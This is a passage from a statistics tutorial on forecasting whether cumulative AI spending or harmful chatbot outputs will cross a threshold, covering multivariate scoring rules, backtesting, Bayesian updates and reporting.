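$$\text{ES} = E\lVert \mathbf X-\mathbf y\rVert - \tfrac12 E\lVert \mathbf X-\mathbf X'\rVert$$

Here $\mathbf y$ is the actual path, and the distance between two paths is the square root of the sum of their squared monthly differences. The energy score is strictly proper, so in theory it detects any error in the joint distribution, but in practice errors in dependence change it only slightly. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, cite an earlier study of two normally distributed amounts in which assuming no correlation when the correlation was perfect changed the score by only 7%.

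This weakness led Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, to propose the *variogram score*, which compares the differences between periods:

$$\text{VS} = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p - E|X_i-X_j|^p\Big)^2$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ set how much each pair of periods counts, and $p$ is usually 0.5. For the small firm, the two bills differ by either 0 or 10, in thousands of dollars. The correct forecaster expects the square root of the difference to average 0.2√10, and the one who assumes independence expects 0.5√10. Their scores are 0.4 and 2.5 respectively if the bills match, and 6.4 and 2.5 if they differ. Since the bills match 80% of the time, the average scores are 1.6 and 2.5.

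Because the variogram score uses only differences, an error that is the same in every period cancels out. A forecast that is 10 too low every month gets the same variogram score as one with no bias, although its annual total is 120 too low. Uncertainty about the general level of spending cancels out too. If a forecaster leaves that uncertainty out of the earlier example, the standard deviation falls from 30 to 22.4 for each month and from 252 to 77 for the year. The differences between months keep the same distribution, so the variogram score doesn't change. The CRPS for single months would reveal this mistake, which is a good reason to use both scores.

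Pic and colleagues note that giving more weight to nearby pairs can reduce noise. *STIPP* (2026), a study of weather forecasts for the French Alps, computes the score only within small groups of neighbouring stations because the score is noisy for weakly correlated quantities. But a score limited to neighbouring months can't distinguish a correlation that fades from one that lasts all year.

Researchers disagree about how serious the energy score's weakness is. In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019), Ziel and Berk give a case where the true correlation is −0.8 and the forecast correlation is 0.3. This error changes the energy score by 5% and the variogram score by about 25%. They rightly argue that such percentages are a poor guide to how well a score separates good forecasts from bad ones, since a small change can be easy to detect if the score varies little by chance. Alexander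 and colleagues compared the scores using eight models fitted to financial data and found that the variogram score with $p=0.5$ did best overall. However, they tested forecasts of several prices on one day, not forecasts of one quantity over time.

*Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) directly measured how often each score detects an error, using 30 test cases at a time and allowing a 5% rate of false alarms. The first column below is for simulated, normally distributed data, where the forecast left out a correlation between all the variables. The other two are for data simulated from a model of solar power production.

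| Score | Correlations left out | Solar: correlations removed | Solar: constant added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, one variable at a time | 8% | 5% | 100% |
| Energy score | 21–25% | 100% | 19% |
| Variogram score | 24% | 100% | 5% |

No score detected all three errors reliably. In the first test, Marcotte and colleagues chose an error size that the *likelihood* (the probability density that a forecast gave to the actual outcome) would detect 80% of the time. The other scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of test cases to match that.

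The forecaster should therefore use the likelihood if the model can supply one. In the budget example, the correct model predicts each month from the previous one with a standard deviation of 18 instead of 30. Over a typical year, this gives the actual path a density about (30/18)¹¹, or 275, times as high as the independent model does. If the true correlation is 0.8, the forecaster can rule out independence with one year of monthly bills, but can't tell from them whether the correlation lasts for the whole year.

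### Backtesting

A *backtest* applies the forecasting method to past dates:

1. Choose a past date and set aside everything recorded after it, including later price lists and model releases.
2. Fit the monthly forecasts and the dependence to the remaining data, and simulate paths to the horizon.
3. Compare the forecast of the total with the actual total, and record the scores.
4. Move the date forward by a month and repeat.

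If the company has grown, past totals may never have come near today's threshold. The forecaster can then use a relative threshold, such as 17% above the forecast total, since 1,400 is about 17% above 1,200.

Coverage is a simple first check. In the budget example, the independent model's 80% interval for the annual total is 1,200 ± 133. If the true standard deviation is 252, only 40% of annual totals fall inside that interval, even though 80% of single months fall inside their own intervals. Over five independent years, we would expect three totals to fall outside. If the interval did cover 80% of totals, the chance of three or more misses in five years would be only 6%.

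Five independent years are hard to find, however. If a firm has 36 months of records and uses the first 12 only for fitting, it can start a 12-month forecast on 13 different dates, but consecutive windows share 11 of their 12 months. For independent normal months, the squared errors of two totals that start $k$ months apart have a correlation of $(1-k/12)^2$. Putting these correlations into the bracket of the variance formula gives 6.2, so the 13 windows are equivalent to 13/6.2, or about 2.1, independent tests. Counting them as 13 independent tests would make the reported margin of error two and a half times too small. With 60 months of records, there are 37 windows, equivalent to about 5 independent tests. If the months themselves are dependent, the equivalent number of tests is even smaller.

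Testing three-month totals gives more separate windows, but it can't reveal dependence over longer gaps. Records from other teams also add tests, though a shared cause affects many teams in the same year. If the totals of ten teams have a pairwise correlation of 0.33, their squared errors have a correlation of about 0.11. The ten teams then provide the equivalent of about five independent tests a year, calculated as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.11).

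The record can provide a baseline for crossing times without a model. For each past date, we count the months until the total from that date reached the threshold. For some of the latest start dates, the record ends before the total reaches the threshold. Dropping only those dates would make short crossing times too common in the baseline. Sande, who studied wind speeds, in effect joins the end of the record to its beginning and continues counting. This would work badly for AI spending that has grown, because last month's high bills would be followed by the first year's low ones. Removing the trend before joining the ends would help.

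### An update after four months

Suppose the firm with the annual budget of 1,400 spends 130 a month from January to April. It has then spent 520, so it will reach the budget if it spends at least 880 over the remaining eight months.

If the months are independent, the first four don't help predict the rest. The remaining eight months total 800 on average, with a standard deviation of 30 × √8 = 84.9. An overrun would require exceeding that average by more than 80, or 0.94 standard deviations, which has a 17% chance.

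If 80% of each deviation carries over, the calculation takes three steps:

1. April was 30 above its forecast, so we expect an excess of 24 in May, 19.2 in June and so on. Over eight months, the excess adds up to 30 × (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁸) = 99.9, and the expected cost rises from 800 to about 900.
2. Each month also brings a new random change with a standard deviation of 18. May's change carries over to all the later months, so its effect on the total has a standard deviation of 18 × (1 + 0.8 + … + 0.8⁷) = 74.9. The changes from June to December contribute 71.1, 66.4, 60.5, 53.1, 43.9, 32.4 and 18. The squares of all eight add up to about 24,870, and the standard deviation is the square root, 158.
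3. The required 880 is now 20 *below* the expected cost, or 0.13 standard deviations, so the chance of an overrun is 55%.

Under this model, the latest month matters more than the earlier ones. If the firm had spent 140 in each of the first three months and 100 in April, the total would still be 520, but April's deviation would be zero and the chance of an overrun would be 31%.

The four months of bills also help show which model fits better. Given the previous month's bill, the dependent model predicted 124 for each of February, March and April, and was off by 6 each time. The independent model predicted 100 and was off by 30. Each of these three bills was therefore 2.6 times as likely under the dependent model, which makes all three together 2.6³, or about 18, times as likely. Real bills would rarely be this steady, so the evidence would usually be weaker.

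A third model, in which the general level of spending is uncertain, gave the same 21.4% chance of an overrun in January as the model in which deviations carry over, but their estimates now differ. After four months at 130, the level model's estimate of the true level is about 123, and its forecast is that spending will stay there instead of drifting back to 100. This makes the chance of an overrun 85%. The four months are about five times as likely under this model as under independence. If the forecaster gave all three models equal weight in January, their weights are now about 75% for deviations that carry over, 21% for an uncertain level and 4% for independence. The weighted average chance of an overrun is 60%.

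### Events that should trigger an update

A forecaster should update the estimate every period, and immediately when something changes the remaining periods.

A price change belongs in the forecast averages. If the vendor raises prices by 10% from May, the expected cost of the remaining months rises to 990 and its standard deviation rises to 173. The chance of an overrun rises from 55% to 74%.

The first cluster of harmful outputs can change an estimate much more. For the earlier chatbot, the model with one unknown rate gave a 5.0% chance of more than 40 harmful outputs in 13 weeks. The model's gamma distribution is equivalent to having observed 4 harmful outputs in 2.6 weeks. If the chatbot then produces 12 harmful outputs in the first three weeks, we add the counts and the weeks, and the estimated rate rises from 1.5 a week to (4 + 12)/(2.6 + 3) = 2.9. The chance of more than 28 further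 harmful outputs in the remaining ten weeks, which would take the total above 40, is now 47%.

But the 12 outputs may have come from one jailbreak that has already stopped working. Under the earlier triggering model, a finished cluster does not help predict the next one, and the chance of more than 40 outputs is then about 6%, compared with 0.1% under a known constant rate. The safety team should find out whether the outputs share a prompt or an account before relying on any of these figures.

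A new model version makes the old record less relevant. A firm can run a sample of its usual tasks on the new version to estimate the new cost. For harmful outputs, the forecaster can give the old evidence less weight. At half weight, the 12 outputs in three weeks become 6 in 1.5 weeks, and the estimated rate is 10/4.1, or 2.4 a week. The forecaster chooses the weight by judging how similar the versions are.

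The forecaster should also update the estimate after new spending caps, patches or changes to the rule that classifies outputs as harmful. They should keep every earlier estimate with its date, because a backtest of only the final estimates would make the method look better than it was.

### What to report

A useful report gives the probability under each plausible model and shows when the crossing is likely to happen. For the firm at the end of April, the chances that spending has reached 1,400 are:

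| By the end of | Independent months | Deviations carry over | Uncertain level |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | under 0.1% | 5% | 4% |
| November | 1% | 27% | 41% |
| December | 17% | 55% | 85% |

The dates show a finance director how much time remains to act. Even under the most pessimistic model, an overrun before November is unlikely.

To find the assumption that moves the answer most, we change one at a time. Starting from 55%, lowering the correlation between neighbouring months from 0.8 to 0.5 gives 35%. A 10% price rise gives 74%. Letting the extra spending last instead of fade gives 85%. The sampling error of a simulation with 10,000 paths would be only half a percentage point. The report could say:

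> As of 30 April, there is about a 60% chance that gross AI charges since 1 January reach $1.4 million by 31 December. Models that fit the record give estimates between 35% and 85%. Charges are unlikely to reach that amount before November. The main uncertainty is whether the extra $30,000 a month is temporary. We assume unchanged prices and no new spending cap. We will update the estimate when May's bill arrives.

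The range from 35% to 85% shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of model. It is not a confidence interval, and a model that nobody considered could give a figure outside it.

### Judging someone else's estimate

A reviewer can find many faults from the report and a few simulated paths, without rerunning the model:

- The sample paths are jagged while the past record is smooth. The forecaster probably drew each period independently.
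- The interval for the total narrows too fast relative to its size as periods are added. In the budget example, the standard deviation is 30% of the mean for one month. For twelve months it is 9% if the months are independent, but 21% with a correlation of 0.8.
- The report describes the general level as uncertain, but across the simulated paths January and December are uncorrelated. The code may redraw the level every month by mistake.
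- The only evidence of accuracy is a good score for single periods. The same score is compatible with any dependence between them.
- The backtest has dozens of windows from a few years of data and a small margin of error. The analyst has probably counted overlapping windows as independent.
- The correlation comes straight from a year or two of data. Such estimates tend to be too low, so the chance of an overrun may be too low as well.
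- No simulated month goes above the highest quantile that the forecasting software supplied. The simulation has cut off the upper tail.
- The probability is exactly zero, or a small multiple of one divided by the number of paths. Too few paths crossed the threshold to give a reliable estimate.
- The probability lies outside the limits that the monthly forecasts alone allow, such as 0% to 66% for the budget in January. There is an error in the calculation.
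- The estimate moves in the same direction at nearly every update. The model probably treats lasting changes as temporary.
- Spending never passes the cap in any path, and the report doesn't mention delays or exceptions. The simulation assumes that the cap works perfectly.
- The report gives one very small probability and no alternative model. The chance that the model is wrong may be far larger than the reported figure.
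- Two readers can't agree on which records would show that the crossing happened. The forecaster hasn't defined the event, and no later result can prove the estimate right or wrong.
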